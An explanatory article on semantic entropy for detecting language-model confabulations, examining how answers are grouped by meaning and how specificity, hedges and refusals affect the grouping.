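# When do two model answers mean the same? Specificity, hedging and failures of transitivity

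## Why sort a model's answers by meaning?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. Asked the same question ten times, it may return ten different strings. Researchers use the variation among these answers to estimate uncertainty. There is some reason to rely on answers that agree, but when they differ widely, each one may be an arbitrary invention. Measuring this variation requires first deciding which answers agree. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" clearly agrees with "It's Paris" and not with "Rome". Many real answers are harder to classify, and how a method sorts them can change its uncertainty score a great deal.

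### Where the variation comes from

At each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or word-piece) in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an answer that opens with "It's" continues differently from one that opens with "Paris". A model's sampled answers are several answers to one question drawn this way, which differ only because of the randomness. Some of the differences are trivial. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10".

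Some variation remains even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and should give the same answer every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. Different orders give slightly different sums, so other people's traffic can change the answer to the same question. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also found that responses vary with batch size, and with the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different line of working.

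### Consistency and abstention concern meanings

People who deploy models want them to "answer consistently" or "abstain when unsure". OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, has a guideline headed "Express uncertainty", which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more exact version, proposing that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, which is 3 points when t is 0.75. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t). This is positive exactly when p is above t, so abstaining scores better when p is below t.

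What is p the probability of, though? Suppose that a model asked for the capital of France produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The numbers come from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), the paper that introduced the best-known measure in this area. No single string reaches 0.75, so a system that looked only at strings would abstain. The answer that the capital is Paris has probability 0.9, well clear of the threshold. (The probability of producing an answer is of course not the probability that it is right. A system that uses one as a stand-in for the other still has to add the strings up by meaning first.)

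Consistency also depends on meaning. A system that answers "10 cents" on Monday and "$0.10" on Tuesday has been consistent in any sense its user cares about. Strings that look nearly identical can also give different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which differs by one letter. Counting shared characters would group these two answers together and might well separate "10 cents" from "$0.10".

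### Entailment and meaning classes

So a method needs a comparison rule to decide whether two answers to a question match. Kuhn and colleagues based theirs on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, which is called mutual entailment (the papers mostly call it bidirectional). Often entailment runs only one way. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse doesn't hold, because many people born in France were born outside Paris. Kuhn and colleagues' rule, called the strict rule here, matches two answers only when each entails the other.

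Answers need to be compared together with their question. On its own, "Paris" is just a name and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues therefore attached the question to both answers before comparing them. They used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller program that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and ran it in both directions. They also labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets, and the program's labels matched theirs about 93% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. Accuracy fell to 61% on a hand-checked set of 100 when they raised the temperature until many answers were jumbles of words from the source passage.

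The aim is to sort all the answers into groups, and verdicts on pairs of answers are enough for this only if matching is an equivalence relation. That means matching must be reflexive (everything matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). "Has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation, so it sorts a roomful of people into groups with each person in exactly one group. "Lives within a mile of" is not an equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. Houses along a road can each be within a mile of the next while the first and last are more than a mile apart.

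In theory, mutual entailment is transitive. If A and B are true in exactly the same circumstances, and so are B and C, then so are A and C. Applied perfectly, this strict rule therefore divides any set of sampled answers into meaning classes, groups of answers that count as having the same meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) defines meanings as a partition of the possible replies, so that every reply has exactly one meaning. The arithmetic that follows depends on this strong assumption about language.

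### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and at its highest when every outcome is equally likely. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers counted by meaning class instead of by wording. Write x for the question, s for a string the model might produce and c for a meaning class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it:

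P(c|x) = Σ P(s|x), over all strings s in c

and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x), over all classes c.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the formula with two versions of the capital-of-France question. In the first, the model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each answer has a different meaning, so each forms its own class. Using natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, and the entropy is 0.94. In the second, "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability. Entropy over strings is still 0.94 because it depends only on the probabilities. Semantic entropy merges "Paris" and "It's Paris" into one class with probability 0.9 because they are judged to mean the same. The terms are then 0.095 for that class and 0.230 for "London", and this merging alone lowers the entropy to 0.33.

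Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so in practice the sum runs over a sample. A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every added token. To adjust for length, researchers often average the log-probabilities over the tokens in the string. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification, although it has had some empirical success.

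They also needed a version for models whose probabilities they couldn't see, as was the case with GPT-4 when they ran their experiments. It simply counts. If n of N sampled answers fall into class c, then n/N stands in for P(c|x):

SE(x) ≈ −Σ (n/N) log (n/N), over all classes c found in the sample.

Ten samples with nine in the Paris class and one in the London class give 0.33 again. Ten samples that all differ in meaning give log 10, about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The counting version performed about as well as the original in their tests. However, according to Liang and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues showed in 2026 that it underestimates the true semantic entropy, as one would expect when a few samples can miss the rarer meanings. Drawing more samples helps but costs money, and Ciosek and colleagues call even ten per question prohibitively expensive for many uses. Their own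 estimator starts from a prior belief about how the meanings are distributed and updates it with each answer. It reached the same detection quality with 59% of the samples.

### What the measure detects

The early evidence came from models that are now old. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions that the model got right, the answers fell into 1.89 meaning classes on average, compared with 3.89 on those it got wrong. When the model had a supporting passage, the gap was smaller, with 1.27 classes on questions it got right and 1.77 on those it got wrong.

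The method became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics. For each of the 30 combinations, they measured how well each uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

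Changing what gets counted brings a solid gain, but a score of 0.790 still means that about one pair in five comes out in the wrong order. No method of this kind can fix some of those errors. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw would have given a different one. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data can repeat it every time in ten samples, and its semantic entropy will be zero. To decide which answers were correct, the researchers had GPT-4 judge whether each one meant the same as a reference answer, so the test of the method also relied on a judgement of sameness.

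By 2026, semantic entropy was a standard reference point. Liang and colleagues call it the foundational method among those that group answers into classes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) includes it in a comparison of uncertainty methods, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) uses a reduced form for multiple-choice questions. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) discusses its use in training.

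### Where was she born?

Multiple-choice answers are easy to sort because the options are fixed, but free-form answers are harder. Suppose someone asks a model "Where was she born?" about a particular woman, and three sampled answers are "France", "Paris" and "Lyon".

"Paris" and "Lyon" each entail "France", but "France" entails neither, and the two cities contradict each other. The strict rule therefore finds no matches and puts each answer in its own class. With three classes, the counting formula gives log 3, about 1.10, the highest value possible for three answers. The model looks as uncertain as it could be, even though all three answers place her birth in the same country. The difficulty is specificity, meaning how finely an answer narrows the possibilities. "France" may be a different answer from "Paris" or a less specific version of the same one, and we can't tell which from the words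 alone.

Suppose a fourth sample reads "probably Paris". "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to an answer. Putting this sample in the same class as "Paris" discards an explicit sign of doubt, which seems wrong for a procedure meant to measure doubt, but giving it a separate class records a disagreement about the city when both answers name Paris. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem in experiments on biographies written by GPT-4, which tended to give long, heavily hedged answers. They got round it by telling the model to answer in as few words as possible.

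The comparison rule could be loosened to address the problem with "France", so that two answers match whenever one entails the other and they don't contradict. "Paris" would then match "France", and "France" would match "Lyon", but "Paris" still wouldn't match "Lyon". Transitivity fails, so no division of the three answers into separate classes is consistent with all three comparisons. Putting them all in one class groups two contradictory cities together, while any division that separates the cities also separates "France" from at least one answer it matches. Calculating the entropy requires a probability for each class, and the loosened rule no longer determines what the classes are.

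## Is a more specific answer a different answer?

"Paris" and "France" can both be correct answers to "Where was she born?" "Paris" entails "France", but not the reverse, so the two answers neither mean the same nor conflict. A comparison rule that returns only "match" or "no match" has to treat them either as equivalent, like "Paris" and "It's Paris", or as conflicting, like "Paris" and "Rome".

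### What the entailment rests on

In the context of the question, "Paris" means "She was born in Paris". Inferring "She was born in France" from this also requires the fact that Paris is in France and the assumption that the answer means the French capital, not Paris, Texas. People add both without noticing. An NLI model can add them only if its training covered them, so it may label a pair of answers naming an obscure village and its county "neutral", even though a local would see the entailment at once.

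The question also affects which answer entails the other. Being born in a city means being born in the country that contains it, but many other facts don't carry over from a city to its country. As answers to "Which place has about two million inhabitants?", "Paris" and "France" contradict each other. If the question is "Where has she never been?", the entailment reverses. A woman who has never been to France has never been to Paris, but one who has never been to Paris may have been to Lyon. A program therefore couldn't rely on a fixed table of cities and countries to decide which answers match. Farquhar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to compare sentence-length answers. They gave it the question along with each pair and asked whether the first answer entailed the second.

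### Kinds of specificity

Answers can differ in specificity even when they aren't about places. For *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compiled thousands of questions with answers at several levels of detail. The first three rows of this table use examples from that paper.

| Difference | More specific | Less specific |
|---|---|---|
| Place within place | Westcliff-on-Sea | Essex, or England |
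| Date within year | December 1, 1958 | 1958 |
| Kind within kind | an American playwright | a playwright |
| Rounded number | 1,283 metres | 1,300 metres |
| Added detail | Paris, in her aunt's flat | Paris |
| Disjunction | Paris | Paris or Lyon |

Dates and places mostly nest. Every day falls in one month and every month in one year, so two dates either conflict or one entails the other. Kinds can overlap without nesting. "An American" and "a playwright" are both true of Elmer Rice, who wrote *The Adding Machine*, but neither entails the other.

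Rounded numbers are hard to compare because they can be read in two ways. Read as an exact length, "1,300 metres" contradicts "1,283 metres", but read as a length to the nearest hundred metres, it follows from "1,283 metres". The answer doesn't indicate which reading is meant, so a program may well report a contradiction where a person would see rounding.

A more specific answer often includes detail that the question didn't ask for. Two answers can add different details, such as "Paris, in her aunt's flat" and "Paris, in the middle of a heatwave". Neither entails the other, though both name the same city.

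A disjunction such as "Paris or Lyon" is less specific than either alternative, just as "France" is less specific than "Paris", because it leaves more possibilities open. Logically, "1998" is also a disjunction, of 365 dates. In conversation, though, someone who says "Paris or Lyon" has more or less admitted to not knowing which, while someone who says "1998" may know the day and not have mentioned it.

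The labels from NLI models hide some of this. Going from "France" to "Paris" adds information, so the inference fails and the label is "neutral". According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), that label covers several logically different situations: the second text may be more specific than the first, it may be about something else, or the context may block the inference. Human annotators have also persistently disagreed about when to use it. Comparing the texts in both directions recovers part of the lost information, because "Paris" and "France" give "entailment" one way and "neutral" the other, while two unrelated statements give "neutral" both ways.

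One answer can be more specific than another without either entailing the other. "Lyon" is a more specific birthplace than "Germany", but the two conflict because Lyon is in France. In *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level*, Kovatchev (2022) built a collection of texts labelled independently for specificity, entailment, contradiction, paraphrase and similarity.

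### The strict rule and a launch date

*Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) gives pseudocode for the strict rule. A new answer joins an existing class only when the labels in both directions are "entailment", so a single "neutral" keeps it out. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) call this "strict entailment" in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* and follow earlier work in using it.

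Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the rule gave the wrong result. The question was when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. LLaMA 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, answered "1 October 1998", and the data set's reference answer was 1998. Of the three sampled answers the paper shows, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The strict rule put the year and the full date in separate classes, so the method treated the model as uncertain and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Entropy over wordings, a cruder measure that semantic entropy usually outperforms, classified this answer correctly.

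Farquhar and colleagues blame overly sensitive clustering. They think the day was probably irrelevant to this question, but allow that splitting the answers would have been correct in some contexts.

Another example from the same table in their paper suggests that the strict rule isn't applied consistently in practice. Asked which sector of construction covers refineries and manufacturing plants, the model twice answered "the industrial sector" and once "the heavy industrial sector". On an ordinary reading, heavy industry is part of industry, so the entailment runs one way, as it does with the dates. But the method put all the answers in one class, and Farquhar and colleagues describe them as meaning the same thing. Most readers would probably agree. Still, the rule's verdicts depend partly on which differences GPT-3.5 happened to detect, since it splits "1998" from "1 October 1998" but merges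 "industrial" with "heavy industrial".

Specificity also affects the marking, which GPT-4 did by comparing the model's answer with the reference. "1 October 1998" doesn't mean exactly the same as "1998", so a marker that required identical meaning would fail the full date when the reference gives only the year, even though the answer is true and more informative. Yona and colleagues cite work suggesting that differences in level of detail account for about 10–15% of the disagreements between human markers and automatic word matching.

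### Ten samples

Suppose that a model answers the BSkyB question ten times, giving "1 October 1998" six times and "1998" four times. The strict rule makes two classes, and the counting formula gives

SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Suppose another model gives "1 October 1998" five times and "3 June 2001" five times. Its entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The first model never contradicted itself, while the second gave two incompatible dates equally often, yet their scores differ by only 0.02. If the second model had split its answers six to four, the scores would have been identical.

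No threshold can fix this, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the classes, not on whether two classes conflict or differ only in detail. The pairwise labels contain that information, but it can affect the score only if it is used to form the classes or added to the calculation in some other way.

McCabe and colleagues' study gives some idea of how often programs separate answers that a person would put together. They collected 131 questions with several possible correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one 100 times. A human annotator then sorted the answers by meaning. On some questions the annotator put all the answers in one class, so every pair should have matched. The program wrongly split 20% of those pairs when GPT-4o-mini judged entailment, and 11% when a smaller NLI model did. Some of the split pairs may have differed in specificity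 and others in something else. McCabe and colleagues point out that wrongly splitting answers can raise the entropy estimate, even though small samples tend to lower it.

### The relaxed rule

Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, called the relaxed rule here, for their experiments on biographies. This rule, which they call a "non-defeating" check, matches two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The strict and relaxed rules use the same pair of labels and differ only when one label is "entailment" and the other is "neutral", which only the relaxed rule counts as a match. Neither rule matches two answers when both labels are "neutral", so the birth in the aunt's flat and the birth in the heatwave still don't match.

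A perfect judge would not need the condition about contradiction. If "Paris" entails "France" and "Paris" could be true, then both could be true together, so they can't contradict each other. The condition matters only because NLI models can mistakenly return "entailment" in one direction and "contradiction" in the other.

Farquhar and colleagues adopted the relaxed rule because of their NLI model, not to deal with specificity. The model, DeBERTa, was small and missed slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, and requiring only one entailment made up for some of the misses. But their setup must also have produced many differences in detail. They broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false, and wrote questions that each claim might answer. For each question, they compared the original claim with three new, very short answers. A full claim will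 often contain more than a short answer. For example, "She was born in Paris in 1950" entails the answer "Paris" to a question about her birthplace, but "Paris" doesn't entail the year. The strict rule would treat these as different answers even if the model had no doubt about either fact.

The relaxed rule puts the six full dates and four bare years in one class, so the entropy is zero. The next table compares the two rules on this set and some others.

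| Ten sampled answers | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Six "1 October 1998", four "1998" | 0.673 | 0 |
| Five "1 October 1998", five "3 June 2001" | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Ten different days, all in 1998 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Ten different days in ten different years | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The relaxed rule separates the first two rows, which the strict rule nearly confuses. It does nothing for the last two. Ten different days in 1998 all agree on the year, but each pair of dates conflicts, so neither rule matches any of them. The relaxed rule helps only when the less specific answer is itself among the samples. (Even then the matches may not sort into classes, because the rule isn't transitive.)

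Very vague answers are a problem for the relaxed rule too. "Somewhere on Earth" follows from any birthplace, so it matches all of them, but it gives the user no useful information.

### Short answers and ignorant ones

Which rule is better depends largely on why a model sometimes leaves out the detail. The model may not know it. Yona and colleagues observe that people often give less specific answers when they know less. Asked when someone was born, a parent gives the full date, while a person who knows them only as a celebrity may give the year or the decade. If models do the same, then when four answers out of ten give only the year, this is a sign that the model is unsure of the day, and the relaxed rule discards that sign.

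The error is worst when the system gives the specific answer. Farquhar and colleagues' method scores an answer drawn separately at a low temperature. Suppose this answer is "Paris" and the ten samples contain "France" nine times and "Paris" once. Under the relaxed rule the entropy is zero, which indicates complete certainty about a city that appears in only one sample. The strict rule gives 0.33, which at least indicates some doubt. If the answer had been "France", all ten samples would have supported it and zero would have been the right score. Entropy does not depend on which answer the system gives, so neither rule can be right in both cases.

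On the other hand, the model may simply have been brief. An early token can commit an answer to "in 1998" or to "on 1 October 1998" even when the model could have given the same full date in both cases. Counting these as rival answers measures variation in style, which semantic entropy was supposed to remove. Asking for the day several times could help to distinguish brevity from ignorance. If the model gives the same day each time, the year-only answers were probably just brief, whereas varying days indicate that the model lacked the full date.

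However, counting more answers as matches doesn't always improve a detector. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared two matching rules on short-answer questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The first required identical normalised text, and the second used entailment judged by a small NLI model. Switching to entailment lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement between answers. The researchers audited 200 of the merged pairs and found that 8% were clearly wrong. These bad merges could explain the drop, although the researchers didn't test how they affected each method. Some of the variation that exact matching counts may also be a real warning sign. The experiment wasn't specifically about specificity, so it is only a weak argument for the strict rule, but it undercuts the assumption that merging paraphrases always improves detection.

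### Does a model know the year when it misses the day?

Yona and colleagues' study gives more direct evidence of how accurately models answer at each level of detail. They asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, and the samples included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". All three have the right year, but standard marking against a full date would count them all as wrong and give no credit for the year. Under both the strict and the relaxed rule, the three answers form three classes, with the maximum entropy of log 3.

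To see how common this is, Yona and colleagues built a test set called GRANOLA-EQ (from "granularity of labels"). They started with EntityQuestions, an existing set of questions made by putting facts from the Wikidata database into templates such as "Where was [X] born?". For each question, they fetched short Wikidata descriptions of the entities in the question and the answer, and had PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, write less specific versions of the answer. For example, the correct answers to "Who is the author of The Adding Machine?" became "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright", ordered from most to least specific. The finished set had 12,452 questions covering 16 types of fact, with an average of 2.9 answers each. The researchers checked 124 questions by hand and found that all the new answers were true, though 6% of the examples included an answer too obvious to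 be informative and 9% had levels out of order.

Each response gets two scores. GRANOLA accuracy counts a response as correct if it matches an answer at any level of specificity. Informativeness gives more credit for more specific matches. A match at level i, where level 1 is the most specific, scores exp(−λ(i−1)), so a larger λ makes the credit fall faster. With λ = 0.5, the first three levels score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

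With greedy decoding, PaLM 2-L matched the most specific answer on 49.5% of questions. Accepting less specific answers added only 5.6 percentage points, and the model matched nothing on the remaining 44.9%. It may still have had partial knowledge that this marking missed. It seldom gave less specific answers, and a full date with the wrong day fails at every level of specificity, even if the month and year are right, because the response as a whole is false.

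Yona and colleagues therefore tried a different way of producing answers, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). The model answers the question several times, and a language model then states what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. The three dates for Mark Bils become "1958". With this method, and with prompts that asked the model to match its level of detail to its confidence, the gap between standard and GRANOLA accuracy grew to nearly 20 points. Part of that gap is automatic, because the two measures mark the same answers and standard marking gives no credit for "1958" when the reference is a full date.

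The breakdown for PaLM 2-M, the medium-sized model, shows more clearly what changed. With greedy decoding, about 50% of its answers were wrong and 5% were correct at a less specific level. DRAG and the other methods all reduced wrong answers to 35–37%. But methods that let the model say "I don't know" did so by abstaining on up to 20% of questions, whereas DRAG abstained on 7% and gave correct but less specific answers on 20%. By subtraction, the share of answers correct at the most specific level must have fallen from around 45% to around 37%, so aggregation seems to have made some correct answers less specific. Still, on a large group of questions, DRAG replaced a wrong answer with a correct but less specific one.

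The pattern was clearest for obscure subjects, which the researchers identified by their Wikipedia page views. As subjects got rarer, standard accuracy dropped steeply, but GRANOLA accuracy levelled off with DRAG, though not with standard decoding.

These results give less reason to suspect that a model gives only the year because it lacks the day, at least for the models tested. When PaLM 2 lacked a detail, it usually made one up and only rarely gave a vaguer answer. If other models behave the same way, a model that lacks the day will mostly give conflicting days. When a few answers give only the year and the rest give the same full date, the model probably just left out the day for brevity. But PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and a model trained to express its uncertainty might well leave out uncertain details. The strict rule would be easier to justify for such a model.

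A general similarity score wouldn't remove the need to decide whether a less specific answer counts as different. Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, which rates how close a response is in meaning to a reference answer. PaLM 2-L's fully specific correct answers averaged 0.83, its correct but less specific answers 0.28, and its wrong answers 0.26. If the reference is "Westcliff-on-Sea", the answer "England" may score about as low as a wrong answer, even though being in Westcliff-on-Sea entails being in England.

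Yona and colleagues also question what the less specific answers prove, because they are easier to guess. A model that has no information about a woman with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" to "Where was she born?" and often be right, while guessing the city would be much harder. If it makes the same guess in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero whether or not she was born there.

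## Does "probably Paris" mean the same as "Paris"?

A model that guesses "Russia" from a woman's name may answer "Russia" or "I'd guess Russia". These answers are equally specific but convey different degrees of confidence. An answer's confidence is distinct from its content, which is how the world would have to be for the answer to be true. "Paris" and "Lyon" differ in content, while "Paris" and "probably Paris" seem to differ only in confidence. If they do, a rule that sorts answers by meaning should put "Paris" and "probably Paris" together. But whether "probably" changes the content is an old question in the philosophy of language, and the main positions on it have different consequences for entailment.

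### Three accounts of "probably"

On one account, which owes most to work by the linguist Angelika Kratzer from the 1970s onwards, words like "might" and "probably" describe a body of information, usually what the speaker knows. "She might have been born in Paris" is true if nothing in that information rules Paris out. "She was probably born in Paris" is true if the information makes Paris more likely than not. "Paris" and "probably Paris" then don't entail each other. She may have been born in Paris although every surviving record points to Lyon, and the records may point to Paris although she was born in Lyon. ("Might" is a little different. Known facts can't rule out anything true, so if the information consists of known facts, "Paris" does entail "it might be Paris".)

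In 2007 the philosopher Seth Yalcin pointed out a difficulty for the view that words like "might" and "probably" describe the speaker's information. "Suppose it's raining and I don't know that it's raining" is easy to follow, but "Suppose it's raining and it might not be raining" sounds contradictory. If "might" described the speaker's information, the second should be as easy to follow as the first. Yalcin and others have argued that such words instead express a state of mind. Someone who says "probably Paris" expresses a credence, or degree of belief, above one half. Expressing a credence isn't the same as stating a fact, so entailment needs a new definition, in which one sentence entails another if anyone who fully accepts the first must also accept the second. Anyone who fully accepts that she was born in Paris has a credence of 1, which is above one half, so "Paris" entails "probably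 Paris", but not the reverse.

A third account treats the hedge as a comment on the assertion. In a 1952 paper on "parenthetical verbs", J. O. Urmson noticed that "I believe" can move around a sentence, as in "She was born, I believe, in Paris". He thought that speakers use such phrases to show how far the hearer should rely on a statement, that the phrases are not part of what is stated, and that adverbs like "probably" often have a similar function. If so, both answers assert that she was born in Paris, and they entail each other.

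| Account of "probably" | Does "Paris" entail "probably Paris"? | Does "probably Paris" entail "Paris"? | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about evidence | No | No | Separate | Separate |
| Expression of credence | Yes | No | Separate | Match |
| Comment on the assertion | Yes | Yes | Match | Match |

None of the three accounts fits every hedge. "No, it was Lyon" is a natural reply to "I think it was Paris", and it corrects the birthplace, not the report of what the speaker thinks. That favours the comment account. But in "If it was probably Paris, start with the Paris archives", nobody has asserted that it was Paris, so "probably" has no assertion to comment on. "The records point to Paris" is explicitly about evidence, and "I'm 70% sure it's Paris" looks most like a credence. An entailment test therefore can't settle how to treat hedged answers in general until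 someone has chosen an account, and whoever builds a clustering program makes that choice, knowingly or not.

### Percentages, alternatives and afterthoughts

The easiest case is "I think it's Paris", which can be matched with "Paris" without losing any information about the birthplace. People write "I think" out of politeness or habit as well as doubt, and a model trained on their writing may do the same.

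A stated percentage is harder to ignore. Read as reports of credence, "Paris, 70%" and "Paris, 90%" contradict each other, because nobody can hold both credences in the same claim at once. A rule that took them literally would therefore separate two answers that name the same city. Dropping a low percentage causes a different problem. "Paris, 40%" leaves a 60% chance that she was born somewhere else, so without the number it becomes a claim that is more likely false than true by the answer's own estimate. Paris may still be the best single candidate if the other 60% is spread over many cities.

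"Paris or Lyon" expresses doubt by naming two cities, so deleting hedge words leaves it unchanged. "Paris, or perhaps Lyon" names the same cities but presents Paris as more likely. A grader told to ignore hedges could count this as either "Paris" or "Paris or Lyon".

"Paris, but I'm not sure" adds a statement about the speaker. Taken literally, the whole answer entails "Paris", because a conjunction entails each of its parts, but "Paris" doesn't entail that the speaker is unsure. On the credence account, by contrast, "Paris" entails "probably Paris" and not the reverse. Most readers would hardly notice a difference between the two hedged answers, so the direction of entailment is a poor guide to how much doubt an answer conveys.

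### Ignoring hedges and forbidding them

Some recent systems settle this with an instruction to the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) have a language model group the sampled answers and tell it to "[i]gnore any linguistic markers of uncertainty or hedging". Their worked example groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris is the capital city of France" and puts an answer naming Berlin in a separate group. The same prompt defines equivalence as entailment in both directions. Under the evidence and credence accounts, that definition would separate the two Paris answers, so the researchers in effect adopt the comment account for grouping.

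They mark answers in the same way. The marking model must disregard hedges and count even a random guess as an attempt, so "My random guess is Paris" earns full marks if Paris is right.

Other researchers stop hedges from appearing. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use the entropy of a model's answers to find which phrase in a question is ambiguous. Their answering prompt allows at most five words and forbids explanations, hedges and qualifiers, such as "I think". Farquhar and colleagues' request for the shortest possible answers had much the same effect. This makes the answers easier to sort but removes evidence of uncertainty. A model that would have answered "I think it's Paris" now answers "Paris", and its uncertainty can affect the entropy only if other samples name a different place.

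### Where do refusals go?

"I don't know" gives no birthplace, so it neither entails nor contradicts "Paris", and both the strict and the relaxed rule treat them as different answers. It is less clear whether refusals such as "I don't know" and "I have no information about her early life" should count as the same answer, since they differ in literal meaning but neither answers the question.

Lee and colleagues' grouping prompt puts every refusal, including "Unknown" and "N/A", into a single class separate from all factual answers. Before calculating entropy, they also apply a procedure for unknown answers from earlier work by Hou and colleagues. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) instead sample 16 answers for each question and remove refusals and any answers cut off by the length limit. They measure the model's confidence as the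 share of the remaining answers that match.

Suppose that ten samples contain "Paris" three times and seven refusals, each worded differently. The treatment of the refusals then largely determines the result.

| Treatment of the seven refusals | Entropy | Share of counted answers naming Paris |
|---|---|---|
| One class for all refusals | 0.611 | 0.3 |
| A separate class for each | 1.973 | 0.3 |
| Discarded | 0 | 1 |

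A confidence score that discards refusals measures only how consistent the model is when it does answer. Such a score is easy to misread, since one "Paris" and 15 refusals would give a confidence of 1 under Matta and colleagues' rule.

If all refusals are grouped in a single class, ten refusals give an entropy of zero, the same as ten firm answers of "Paris". That is acceptable for detecting confabulations, because a refusal contains no invented answer. But as a measure of the model's knowledge of her birthplace, entropy then fails to distinguish complete ignorance from complete certainty. Reporting the number of refusals next to the entropy would prevent the confusion.

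The middle row of the table is usually a mistake, and there is some evidence of how often programs make it. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, checked their clustering on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each question ten times, and an NLI model sorted the answers by the strict rule. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 then judged whether each class held only equivalent answers and whether different classes differed in meaning. The researchers reviewed its judgements by hand and put the clustering's accuracy at 94%. The errors were mainly non-answers that the NLI model had put in separate classes, often wordy refusals or remarks beginning "I am not sure, but...".

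The audit was small, and the reviewers checked Claude's verdicts rather than sorting the answers themselves, so they may have missed errors that Claude missed. Lamb and colleagues also gave the model example answers that encouraged concise replies. Longer answers would probably contain more wordy refusals, and the NLI model might split more of them. Splitting refusals raises the entropy, so a system that withholds high-entropy answers would withhold an answer on a question the model mostly declined, which is often the right decision. But anyone who reads the entropy as a count of rival answers would be badly misled.

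However, not all refusals belong in the same class. "The passage doesn't say where she was born" is a confident claim about the passage. When Yeh and colleagues score the confidence expressed in an answer, one that firmly points out missing information should score near 100, while other abstentions and random guesses should score near 0. One of their question sets, SQuAD 2.0, deliberately includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying passage, and for these the firm refusal is correct. Grouping it with "I don't know" would treat a right answer as equivalent to a failure to answer.

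### Ten answers that all name Paris

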